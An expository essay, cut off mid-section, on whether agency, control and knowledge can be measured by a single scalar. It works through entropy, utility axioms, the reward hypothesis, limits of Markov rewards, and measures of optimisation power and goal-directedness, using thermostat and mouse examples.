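# Can agency, control and knowledge about a system be captured by a single scalar?

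## What are agency, control and knowledge, and what would one number for them have to do?

Agency, in the broad sense shared by biologists, philosophers and computer scientists, is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. A scalar is a single real number, such as a weight in kilograms, so things measured by it can be put in a single order from low to high. Researchers have proposed scalars for how strongly a system pursues goals, how much it controls, and how much information it has about what it controls. The proposals come from control theory (the engineering of systems that regulate other systems), information theory, decision theory and agent foundations, a small field that looks for exact definitions of words like "agent" and "goal". These fields use the same words in slightly different ways.

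### A room heater and its parts

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, opens with a thermostat that lights a house's gas furnace when the room falls slightly below a chosen temperature and shuts it off when the room rises slightly above it. A controller is anything that chooses actions affecting another system. Here, the controller is the thermostat's switching logic. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into actions. Engineers call this rule a control law, as in a University of Illinois course on control systems.

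Disturbances are outside influences that the controller does not choose, such as heat leaking through the walls and roof, the wind picking up, or someone leaving a door open. The setting consists of the house and furnace, the way they warm and cool, the disturbances, and the temperature at the start of the day. A timer that ran the furnace for ten minutes every hour would also be a controller, but a blind one, because its actions would not depend on the state of the room.

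From here on, control means the capacity to bring a system to chosen states and keep it there. Some engineers define it more narrowly. A Caltech textbook, for example, reserves the word for the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies it more broadly, to governments and schoolteachers, but adds two conditions worth keeping. The goal must not be certain to happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise, and success must not come from luck, so a lottery winner did not control the draw. By the first condition, a heater shows no control in July, when the room would stay above 65°F without it.

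Knowledge means information about a system's state (how warm a room is now) or its dynamics (how fast a house cools with the furnace off). A model is anything that yields predictions about the system. A controller needs information that it can use and that concerns the right thing. The Pearson chapter gives the example of a thermostat set to 68°F in a living room with a lit fireplace, while somebody in the study freezes. The thermostat's reading is accurate for the living room but doesn't measure the temperature in the study.

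Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains a system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats behaviour as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that the system is optimising something. For example, we can predict the heater's switching fairly well by supposing that it "aims" at 65°F.

"Agency" is the most disputed of these words. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as the authority to change the control arrangement while the system runs. On that definition, an ordinary thermostat with a fixed rule is autonomous but has no agency, while one that learns its target temperature from the household's habits would have some. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from four conditions (a boundary, actions that originate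 inside it, a goal, and adaptation in light of that goal) and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on a prior choice by the observer. For instance, an observer can draw the thermostat's boundary in several places. This dispute is a reason to ask about the narrower quantities one at a time.

### Entropy and mutual information

The best-established scalar in this area measures uncertainty. In Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory, the entropy of a variable whose outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ is

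H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is base e. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A two-headed coin has zero entropy.

Shannon required such a measure to vary continuously with the probabilities and to increase with the number of outcomes when they are equally likely. He also required that splitting one choice into two successive choices leave the total unchanged, once the second choice is weighted by how often it arises. For example, outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 can be chosen directly, or by tossing a fair coin and then, half the time, making a further choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The entropy is 1 + ½ × 0.918 ≈ 1.46 bits either way. Shannon proved that only the formula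 above meets all three requirements, up to the choice of unit. But he wrote that the theory did not need this proof, and that the real justification for the definitions lay in their implications, such as how many binary digits it takes to transmit a message. A scalar for agency or control should probably also be judged by its implications.

Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a sensor reports only "cold" or "warm", the room is in each state half the time, and one reading in a hundred is wrong. How much does a reading tell the controller? The tempting answer is 0.99 bits, one bit less the errors. Shannon, who worked through the same numbers for a noisy communication line, explained why this is too generous: the receiver does not know which readings are the wrong ones. After a reading, the remaining uncertainty is

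−(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits,

and so the mutual information is 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits. In general it is the entropy of the room's state minus the entropy that remains once the reading is in.

If someone replaces the sensor with a coin toss, the readings are still right half the time. Counting correct readings would give the coin a score of half a bit, but the formula correctly gives zero.

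A sensor that always reports warm as cold and cold as warm has zero accuracy, yet it still carries a full bit of information, because anyone who knows about the fault can invert the reading. A controller that takes the same readings at face value will heat the room when it is warm and leave it cold when it is cold. So mutual information measures what some suitable policy could infer from a reading, though the installed policy may not infer it.

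### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that "agency comes down to one number" may have any of three claims in mind.

One claim is that a single utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, captures everything the agent wants. Another is that one number measures effort, or its equivalent in a machine, meaning how strongly the system pursues its goals. The last is that one number measures ability, meaning how much the system can achieve or how much it knows.

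None of these implies the others. The same utility function may fit two mice that both prefer cheese to no cheese, even if one walks straight to the cheese and the other wanders about. So we can't tell from the utility function how strongly either mouse pursues the cheese.

Pursuing a goal is also distinct from being able to achieve it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks whose heights it measures badly. It will often pick the wrong blocks, but they still count it as fully goal-directed if it makes full use of the measuring skill it has. They criticize earlier work on AI for often equating goal-directedness with task performance. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the extreme case of an imaginary stone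 that craves cheese. Because the stone cannot move, nothing it does could reveal the craving.

A single number can measure ability even when none can describe wants. For example, a household may care about both warmth and its gas bill but refuse to say how many dollars a degree is worth. No single utility function then describes what the household wants, but the furnace's maximum heat output is still a single number.

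The claim about ability is two claims, one about knowledge and one about control. A thermometer in an unheated room provides information about the temperature but doesn't change it, while a furnace on a timer heats the room without using any information about it. An argument that establishes one of these scalars therefore doesn't support the others, so it helps to check which one a given theorem is about.

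### What a useful scalar has to do

The number should at least rank systems in a meaningful order, which is difficult for controllers. A common proposal measures optimisation by how small a target the system hits within a space of possibilities. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) points out that this works well for a search procedure, which tries many candidates and keeps the best, because those candidates can be counted. A guided missile flies only one path, so its score depends on which other paths we say it might have flown and what we assume an unguided missile would have done. A score that counted only success would also rank a bottle cap above most thermostats, because the cap keeps water in almost perfectly, though it has no sensors and nothing to adjust. Demski thinks a decent measure of "control power" could rank the thermostats higher.

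The number should also stay the same when somebody relabels the outcomes. Writing 65°F as 18.3°C does not make a heater better. Entropy meets this requirement, since shuffling the probabilities among the outcomes leaves the sum unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues require a version of this for their own measure, whose score must not change when someone adds a constant to a utility function or multiplies it by any number other than zero.

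Regrouping outcomes, unlike renaming them, can change the number. If an observer distinguishes only "cold" from "warm", with equal odds, the room has 1 bit of entropy. If the observer distinguishes eight equally likely temperatures, the same room has 3 bits. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can also change with how finely the variables are divided. Goals can be specified more or less finely too. Rajcic and Søgaard mention the difference between wanting to win a tennis match and wanting to win it by some margin. It seems too strict to require that a scalar stay the same under every regrouping. A fairer requirement is that whoever reports the number also report the list of outcomes behind it, which is close to what Abel and colleagues mean when they say that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame.

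The most useful property of such a number, and the hardest to get, is prediction in untested settings. People want a number for control so they can predict what will happen when conditions change, not just summarise past trials. A heater that held 65°F on every day of October may fail in January because, as Pearson notes, the furnace has to produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day. A perfect October average contains no information about that spare capacity. Measures of goal-directedness have a similar problem. MacDermott and colleagues admit that two nearly identical policies can receive very different scores if their first steps differ and lead them to different parts of the environment, where they then spend their time.

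### Two controllers and a partial order

Some recent frameworks use several measures instead of a single score. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recommends separate measures for, among other things, whether a system acts at the right time and whether it stays within its mandate. *A Matter of Time* (2026) offers several metrics and warns that none is enough alone, since a system can score high on reorganising itself simply because it is unstable. The choice to keep measures separate does not show that combining them would mislead anyone, but a small example does.

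Controller A scores 0.9 in one setting and 0.3 in another. Controller B scores 0.5 and 0.6.

| | First setting | Second setting | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Controller B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

With equal weights, A leads. If the first setting has weight w and the second 1 − w, A's average is 0.3 + 0.6w and B's is 0.6 − 0.1w. The two are equal when 0.7w = 0.3, or w = 3/7, so B leads when the first setting's weight is below about 43 per cent, even though neither controller has changed. The weights reflect where somebody expects to use the controllers, and a reader who sees only "0.60 against 0.55" cannot tell what that assumption was.

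The averages also depend on the scale. If the scores show only which performance is better, and not by how much, we could just as legitimately use their logarithms. Ranking by the equally weighted average of the logarithms is the same as ranking by the product of the scores. A's product is 0.27 and B's is 0.30, so B now ranks above A, even though taking logarithms didn't change the order of the individual scores.

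Some controllers can be ranked without choosing weights or a particular scale. One controller dominates another if it does at least as well in every setting and better in at least one. A dominates a third controller with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, so that controller scores lower than A under any positive weights. Neither A nor B dominates the other. Dominance therefore gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked, whereas a scalar ranks every pair, apart from ties. To get from the partial order to a scalar, somebody has to add information, usually weights or a rule such as "judge by the worst setting", which here would favour B.

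Such pairs occur in ordinary engineering. The Pearson chapter compares two cruise controls for a car that should hold 65 mph, using a simplified model that leaves out how the car's speed responds over time. The open-loop version sets the throttle once and never measures the speed. The car holds exactly 65 on a level road but slows to 60 on a 1 per cent uphill grade. The feedback version adjusts the throttle in proportion to the gap between desired and measured speed, and the car runs at about 64.4 on the level and 64.3 on the hill. The open-loop version has the smaller average error only if hills make up less than about 13 per cent of the drive.

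Here a better design can break the tie without weights. Engineers commonly raise the reference speed slightly, by a factor of 101/100, to cancel the feedback version's error on flat road. The feedback version then matches the other version on the flat and misses by only 0.05 mph on the hill, so it dominates, and we can choose it without knowing how hilly the road is.

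## Can everything an agent wants be written as one number?

A single utility function can capture all of an agent's preferences, including those between gambles, if the preferences satisfy four axioms. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved this in 1947. People still disagree about whether real agents satisfy the axioms and how much we can learn from the resulting number.

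### The four axioms

The theorem is about lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The axioms are:

- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
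- Independence. The agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when it likes pA + (1 − p)C at least as much as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity. If the agent ranks A, B and C in that order, some probability p makes it indifferent between B and the lottery pA + (1 − p)C.

Independence is the least obvious of these. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a choice between two coins that are equally likely to land heads. One yields an apple on heads, the other yields a banana on heads, and both yield chocolate on tails. Somebody who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, however likely heads is, because both coins yield the same thing on tails.

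Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that is higher for preferred lotteries and that treats chance by averaging:

u(pA + (1 − p)C) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C).

We can find the numbers by asking what probabilities would make an agent indifferent between a gamble and a certain outcome. Suppose a household prefers a room at 65°F to one at 55°F, and prefers both to burst pipes. We assign 65°F a utility of 1 and burst pipes a utility of 0. If the household is indifferent between 55°F for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of 65°F and a 10 per cent chance of burst pipes, then 55°F has a utility of 0.9.

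### What the number means

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. We could have given 65°F a utility of 1,000 and burst pipes −500, and then 55°F would have been 850. In general, we can multiply u by any positive number and add any constant without changing any preferences, much as we can switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Only ratios of differences stay the same. On both scales, the step from 55°F to 65°F is one ninth as large as the step from burst pipes to 55°F.

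Utility therefore doesn't measure how strongly an agent wants something. A household with utilities in the thousands does not want warmth more than one with utilities between 0 and 1. The utility function also leaves out how hard the agent tries to get what it prefers, as with the two mice and the cheese.

### Preferences with gaps

If an agent's preferences violate an axiom, a single number fails to represent them in a way that depends on the axiom. In the simplest case, the preferences are cyclical, and the agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function u can represent these preferences, because u(A) would have to be larger than itself.

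Incomplete preferences are more interesting because they seem reasonable. Take the household that refuses to say how many dollars a degree is worth, and suppose it will say only that each extra degree is worth between $1 and $3 on the monthly bill. It must choose between 62°F for $100 and 65°F for $106. At $1 a degree, the extra warmth is worth $3, which is less than the extra $6 it costs. At $3 a degree, it is worth $9, which is more. So the household has no preference between the two.

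This differs from indifference. If the household were indifferent, cutting the warmer option's bill to $105 would lead it to choose that option. But the household still cannot choose, because the extra $5 lies between $3 and $9. No single utility function reproduces this pattern, since it would have to give the two options equal values, and any small improvement to one would then break the tie.

A set of utility functions does reproduce it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that any agent who satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness has a set of utility functions, and ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set does. In the example, the set contains one function for each price between $1 and $3 a degree. The theorem covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones,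 and the set is unique in a well-defined sense. The result has the same form as dominance between controllers, with utility functions in place of settings.

Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under suitable conditions, one function can still agree with every preference the agent does have. Here, pricing a degree at $2 gives such a function. But that function also ranks pairs the household left unranked, and someone who sees only the function cannot tell which rankings came from the household.

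### Strict priorities

Another household might prefer any gain in safety to any amount of comfort, and consider comfort only when options are equally safe. Such preferences are called lexicographic because they rank options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. They are complete and transitive, but the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in the 1950s that no real-valued function represents them when safety and comfort vary continuously.

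To see why, let safety take any value between 0 and 1, let the room be either warm or cold, and suppose that a function u did represent these preferences. At each safety level s, u gives the warm room a higher number than the cold one, which leaves an interval between them. At any higher safety level t, the agent prefers even the cold room to the warm room at s, so the interval for t lies entirely above the interval for s. No two intervals overlap, and each contains a fraction, such as 3/8, so we would need a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1. But fractions can be put in a list (first, second, third and so on) and the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot, so there are not enough fractions and u cannot exist.

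The problem doesn't arise when there are finitely many levels. If safety and comfort each run from 0 to 9 in whole steps, the number 10 × safety + comfort ranks every option correctly.

Probabilities form a continuum too, so the problem returns once the household faces gambles. Suppose there are only three outcomes: safe and warm, safe and cold, and a house fire. A household with strict priorities refuses any gamble that adds a chance of fire, however small, in exchange for warmth. If there is no chance of fire, it prefers the warm room. So no probability of fire makes it indifferent between the gamble and staying safe and cold, and continuity fails.

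In practice, a single number can still come close. If nobody can distinguish probabilities that differ by less than one in a thousand, setting the penalty for fire at more than 1,000 times the value of warmth gives the same choices. When exactness matters, theorists use a list of utilities and compare them in order of priority. Bowling and colleagues trace this approach to Melvin Hausner, who dropped the continuity axiom in 1953. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for applying it to decisions made step by step.

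### Limits on an average

Independence fails for some goals that include a constraint. Suppose a household wants as much warmth as possible, provided that its expected bill is no more than $100. Plan A warms the house by 5 degrees for $100. Plan B warms it by 8 degrees for $140, which is over budget, so the household prefers A. If each plan is instead combined with a 50 per cent chance of leaving the furnace off, which costs nothing, then on average A gives 2.5 degrees for $50 and B gives 4 degrees for $70. Both are within budget and B is warmer, so the household now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use a case of this form to show that such goals can violate independence, and a similar case to show that they can violate continuity.

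The reversal happens because the limit applies to the average. If the household could not pay any single bill above $100, the mixture with B would still carry a 50 per cent chance of a bill it could not pay. So it helps to check whether a constraint really applies to an average before concluding that the goal cannot be written as one number.

### Rewards summed over time

The utility function described so far assigns a number to a whole outcome. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, the program instead receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to maximise the total. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of these rewards.

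Bowling and colleagues worked out what preferences must be like for the reward hypothesis to be true. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The four axioms guarantee a utility function over histories, and we can define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step changes the utility. This makes the hypothesis true almost by definition, but calculating that reward may require remembering the entire history. It is more useful to ask when a Markov reward exists, meaning one that depends only on the latest observation and action.

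This needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for a single step t followed by A. The axiom requires each step t to have a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for all A and B the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

If we take expected utilities and rearrange, we get

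u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

Putting the same step before two futures may shrink the gap between them, even to zero, but must never reverse their order. When γ(t) is 1, the gap stays the same. If a fair coin decides between a wonderful future and a dull one, and a delay has to come before one of them, an agent with γ(t) = 1 does not care which one is delayed.

The rest of the proof is short. Let B be the empty history, give it a utility of 0, and let the reward r(t) be the utility of the single step t. The equation becomes

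u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A).

Applying it again to each later step turns the utility of any history into a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the γ values of the steps before it. Conversely, any Markov reward of this kind satisfies all five axioms.

We can still multiply all the rewards by a positive number, but we can no longer add a constant to each one, because a bonus of 1 per step would favor longer histories.

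### A task that no Markov reward can express

The fifth axiom rules out some ordinary goals. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer can always find a Markov reward for a task. In one version, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and the reward must give all of them the same total and every other policy a lower one. Their simplest example where no such reward exists is an "exclusive or" task with two states and two actions, in which the acceptable policies are the ones that use each action exactly once.

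For example, suppose a heater can run in the morning, in the evening, both or neither, and its owner wants it to run exactly once a day. Evening follows morning whatever the heater does, so its actions do not affect which state comes next. Let m₁ and m₀ be the rewards for running and not running in the morning, and e₁ and e₀ the same for the evening.

| Morning | Evening | Acceptable? | Total reward |
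|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Yes | m₁ + e₀ |
| Off | On | Yes | m₀ + e₁ |
| On | On | No | m₁ + e₁ |
| Off | Off | No | m₀ + e₀ |

The two acceptable totals add up to m₁ + m₀ + e₁ + e₀, and so do the two forbidden ones. If both acceptable schedules have the highest possible total, M, then the forbidden totals also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both must equal M. Any reward that makes both acceptable schedules optimal therefore makes the forbidden ones optimal too. Allowing the acceptable totals to differ doesn't help, because if each were larger than each forbidden total, the two sums couldn't be equal. Discounting the evening's rewards doesn't help either. Abel and colleagues add that no change to the discount, or to how actions lead from state to state, makes the task expressible.

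Under the fifth axiom, putting the same step before two futures must never reverse their ranking. The task violates this because the owner prefers the heater off in the evening if it was on in the morning, and on if it was off.

However, a single utility function can still represent this preference. If a day has a utility of 1 when the heater ran exactly once and 0 otherwise, all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold. The problem comes from splitting that utility into rewards that ignore the past. If the evening state includes a record of whether the heater ran in the morning, the designer can reward "off" when it ran and "on" when it didn't.

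The same remedy works for Bowling and colleagues' example about risk. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it got, so that the total is always 1. This requires remembering the first number.

Abel and colleagues tested how often tasks are inexpressible by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each condition, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. These results suggest that the heater puzzle is not a rare exception, but they don't show how often a designer would encounter such a task, because people may not choose tasks at random. For a given finite environment, an efficient algorithm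 can find a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who is unsure where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to express the task as a single reward.

### Is a scalar reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) extended the debate from goals to intelligence. It proposed that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence could all arise from maximising a reward in a sufficiently rich environment. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. Silver and colleagues distinguish this proposal from the reward hypothesis because it concerns the abilities that emerge from pursuing a goal. But they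 also wrote that one scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that agents need a vector, a list of separate rewards. They accept that a scalar is enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation. One of their main objections is that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose an autonomous taxi can choose among three policies, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the weighted sum for the compromise, (4, 4), is always 4, while the better of the two extremes gets at least 5. So no weights select the compromise, even though neither extreme beats it on both speed and safety.

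That is a good argument against weighted sums, but a scalar doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The rule "take the lower of the two scores" also produces one number per policy, and it selects the compromise. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case when rewards arrive step by step, because the lower of two totals is generally not the sum of the lower rewards at each step. They also argue that a scalar cannot represent a lexicographic ordering, which is true for a continuum of outcomes but not for a finite list of sure outcomes.

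Silver and colleagues argued that scalar reward is the general problem and multi-objective learning is a special case of it. Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar reward is the special case, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. They are right about the mathematics, but the vector alone does not determine a choice. In their proposal, the agent learns policies for many possible trade-offs and then uses a utility function to select one. If that function gives each policy a number, the agent still uses a scalar to make its final choice.

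The best reason to keep the vector is that goals change. An agent that has recorded speed and safety separately can immediately rescore a journey if safety starts to count double, but an agent that has recorded only a total of 7 cannot. Vamplew and colleagues also think that separate objectives would make an AI system's choices easier to explain and correct. They compare one of Silver and colleagues' examples, an agent rewarded for every round pebble it collects, to the thought experiment in which a machine consumes the world's resources to make paperclips. That danger would be a reason not to build such agents even if one number could express every goal.

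Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, so the brain seems to have no fixed exchange rate between them. But this shows less than they suggest. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), a more recent paper on their side of the debate, accepts that a single function can combine several drives and that the description of the state can include their changing weights. Hunger is then part of the situation in which the animal values food. The paper argues instead that biological goals are minimum requirements, which violate independence in the same way as the household's expected bill. I find this less persuasive for survival than for budgets, because an animal can starve in one bad winter even if its food supply is adequate on average.

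Bowling and colleagues report a 2022 proof by Shuwa Miura that vectors of Markov rewards can express strictly more tasks than a single Markov reward. They add that every extra task violates at least one of the five axioms, so whether the result counts against scalars depends on whether a sensible goal may violate them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies which multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks a Markov reward can express.

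The disagreement matters in practice for AI systems that learn from human judgements. Developers usually ask people which of two outputs they prefer and condense the answers into one reward. *LEMUR* (2026) still describes the reward hypothesis as a key premise of the field, but warns that this method can blur distinct criteria together. It instead learns a separate reward from each stream of feedback and trains policies for a range of trade-offs between them.

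### Every behaviour maximises something

Some critics had a more basic complaint about *Reward is enough*. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls its claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". The worry is that we can describe anything as maximising a reward if we can choose the reward afterwards.

Any policy that always does the same thing after the same history maximises some utility function. One such function gives a history a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the policy would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. This works for a thermostat, a timer that ignores the room, and a stone whose only "action" is to lie still. Every behaviour, including random behaviour, maximises a function that gives every history the same number.

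Requiring a Markov reward does not solve the problem, because we can give any policy that depends only on the current state a reward of 1 whenever it does what it was going to do anyway. In the heater example, no Markov reward singles out both acceptable schedules together, but it is easy to write one for either schedule alone. An observer who sees a heater run every morning and never in the evening can therefore always find a reward that fits.

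Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, but they make the stronger claim that intelligence would emerge from maximising many different, often simple, rewards. This claim is about what happens when agents learn, so the existence of a fitting reward is not evidence for it. Bowling and colleagues define goals by preferences over histories, not by policies, for a related reason. If a goal were just a policy, an agent could achieve it by following instructions, without needing intelligence.

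A utility function is informative when it could have turned out to be wrong. The function built from a thermostat's own switching can't be wrong about that switching, but it also can't predict anything we didn't already put into it. The hypothesis that the thermostat maximises closeness to 65°F does make predictions, because it derives the switching from the room's temperature. If somebody swapped the wires so that the "on" signal shut the furnace off, a controller that maximised closeness to 65°F and could learn about the new wiring would start sending the opposite signal. An ordinary thermostat would keep signalling "on" while the room got colder, so the hypothesis would fail. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness answers the triviality problem in a similar way, by scoring how well such a hypothesis predicts what a system does.

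## Can the strength of goal pursuit be measured by one number?

A utility function describes what an agent prefers, but not how strongly the agent steers toward it. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure of this strength called optimisation power. It depends on how many outcomes would have been at least as good as the one the agent reached:

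optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes).

If a safe has ten switches and opens for only one of their 1,024 combinations, somebody who opens it has reached the best of 1,024 outcomes and scores 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached. The formula needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, so it doesn't require the axioms about gambles.

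### The list of outcomes and the baseline

An observer who lists only "open" and "closed" counts the 1,023 outcomes in which the safe stays closed as one. The person who opened the safe then reached the better of two outcomes, so the same feat scores 1 bit.

Weighting outcomes by their probability solves this problem. If the switches would otherwise be in a random position, "closed" has a probability of 1,023/1,024 however finely we divide it, and the score is 10 bits again. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, takes this approach, comparing what happened with a default distribution that describes what would have happened without the optimiser.

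The score now depends on the default. Suppose an unheated house would stay at 65°F or above on half of the days in May, but on only one in 1,024 days in January. A heater that keeps it at 65°F scores 1 bit in May and 10 bits in January. The score describes how much difference the heater makes in a particular setting, so we can't read it as a property of the heater.

Learning how the heater works doesn't change the default, because the default describes the room without the heater. This addresses some critics' worry that a score built on probabilities must shrink as the observer learns more, since someone who fully understands the heater isn't surprised to find the room warm. We could estimate the default by leaving the heater off on some days and recording the temperature.

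Luck is a bigger problem, because a person who wins a one-in-a-million lottery scores about 20 bits. Averaging over many attempts helps, but someone who picks at random among 1,024 outcomes, ranked without ties, still averages about 1.4 bits. A positive score is therefore not evidence of goal pursuit.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) rules out most luck by definition. An optimising system, in Flint's definition, tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. A heated room qualifies because it returns to 65°F after somebody opens a door, but a capped water bottle doesn't, because the cap can't put spilled water back. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also qualifies, so the definition covers many systems that few people would call agents.

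Flint's definition suggests several numbers, such as how much larger the set of starting points is than the target and how big a disturbance the system can absorb. He also asks whether we can separate the optimiser from what it optimises, and how easily we could give the optimiser a new target. The heater ranks above the ball on both of these, since we can unplug it or turn its dial. But a ball in a deep bowl may recover from bigger disturbances than a weak heater can, so these features don't give a single ranking of systems.

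### Predicting behaviour from a goal

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure based on behaviour instead of outcomes, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MEG is a number for how much attributing goals helps with that prediction.

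The calculation requires a prediction of what a system with a given utility function would do. It would be too strict to predict perfect choices, because an agent can pursue a goal clumsily. So for each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches this level while being as random as possible in every other respect. This gives a family of predictions, from completely random behaviour to perfect optimisation, that assume nothing about the agent except its goal and its level of success. MEG uses whichever member of the family best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and measures how much better it does than a uniformly random guess:

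MEG = max over p of the average of Σ [ln p(action | observation) − ln(1/n)].

Here p ranges over the family, n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and the average is over what the system actually does.

In the main example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or right, and then moves left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. For a single decision like this, each policy in the family chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the better action becomes almost certain.

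Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which also gives an 80 per cent chance of moving toward the cheese. Its average log probability is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A random guess gets ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. If the mouse always moves toward the cheese, the prediction can be perfect and the score is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

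| How often the mouse moves toward the cheese | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores zero. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but the hypothesis that it wants cheese doesn't help us predict it.

### Three properties of the measure

In the first of three propositions, MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, as they required. Simpler methods fail this test. If we fix β at 1, doubling the utilities raises the average log probability for the mouse that always finds the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse were pursuing the cheese more strongly. MEG avoids this because it fits β to the behaviour, so doubling the utilities just halves β.

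The score is provably never negative and never exceeds the sum of ln n over all decisions. A uniformly random policy scores zero. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one.

The third proposition is that a system has zero goal-directedness toward anything it cannot affect. If nothing the system does changes its expected utility, it can achieve only one level of utility, and the most random way to do so is to act at random. The family then contains only the random policy, which cannot beat a random guess.

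Often nobody knows the utility function. We can then choose some variables the system might care about, compute the score for every utility function over them, and keep the highest. For the mouse and the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions, since the mouse could want the cheese, want to avoid it, or be indifferent.

MacDermott and colleagues also show that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through certain intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait for the distant outcome to find evidence of goal pursuit. But for the same reason, a high score for an intermediate variable doesn't show that the system pursues it for its own sake.

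### Two experiments on the edge of a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square above where its move would have taken it. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

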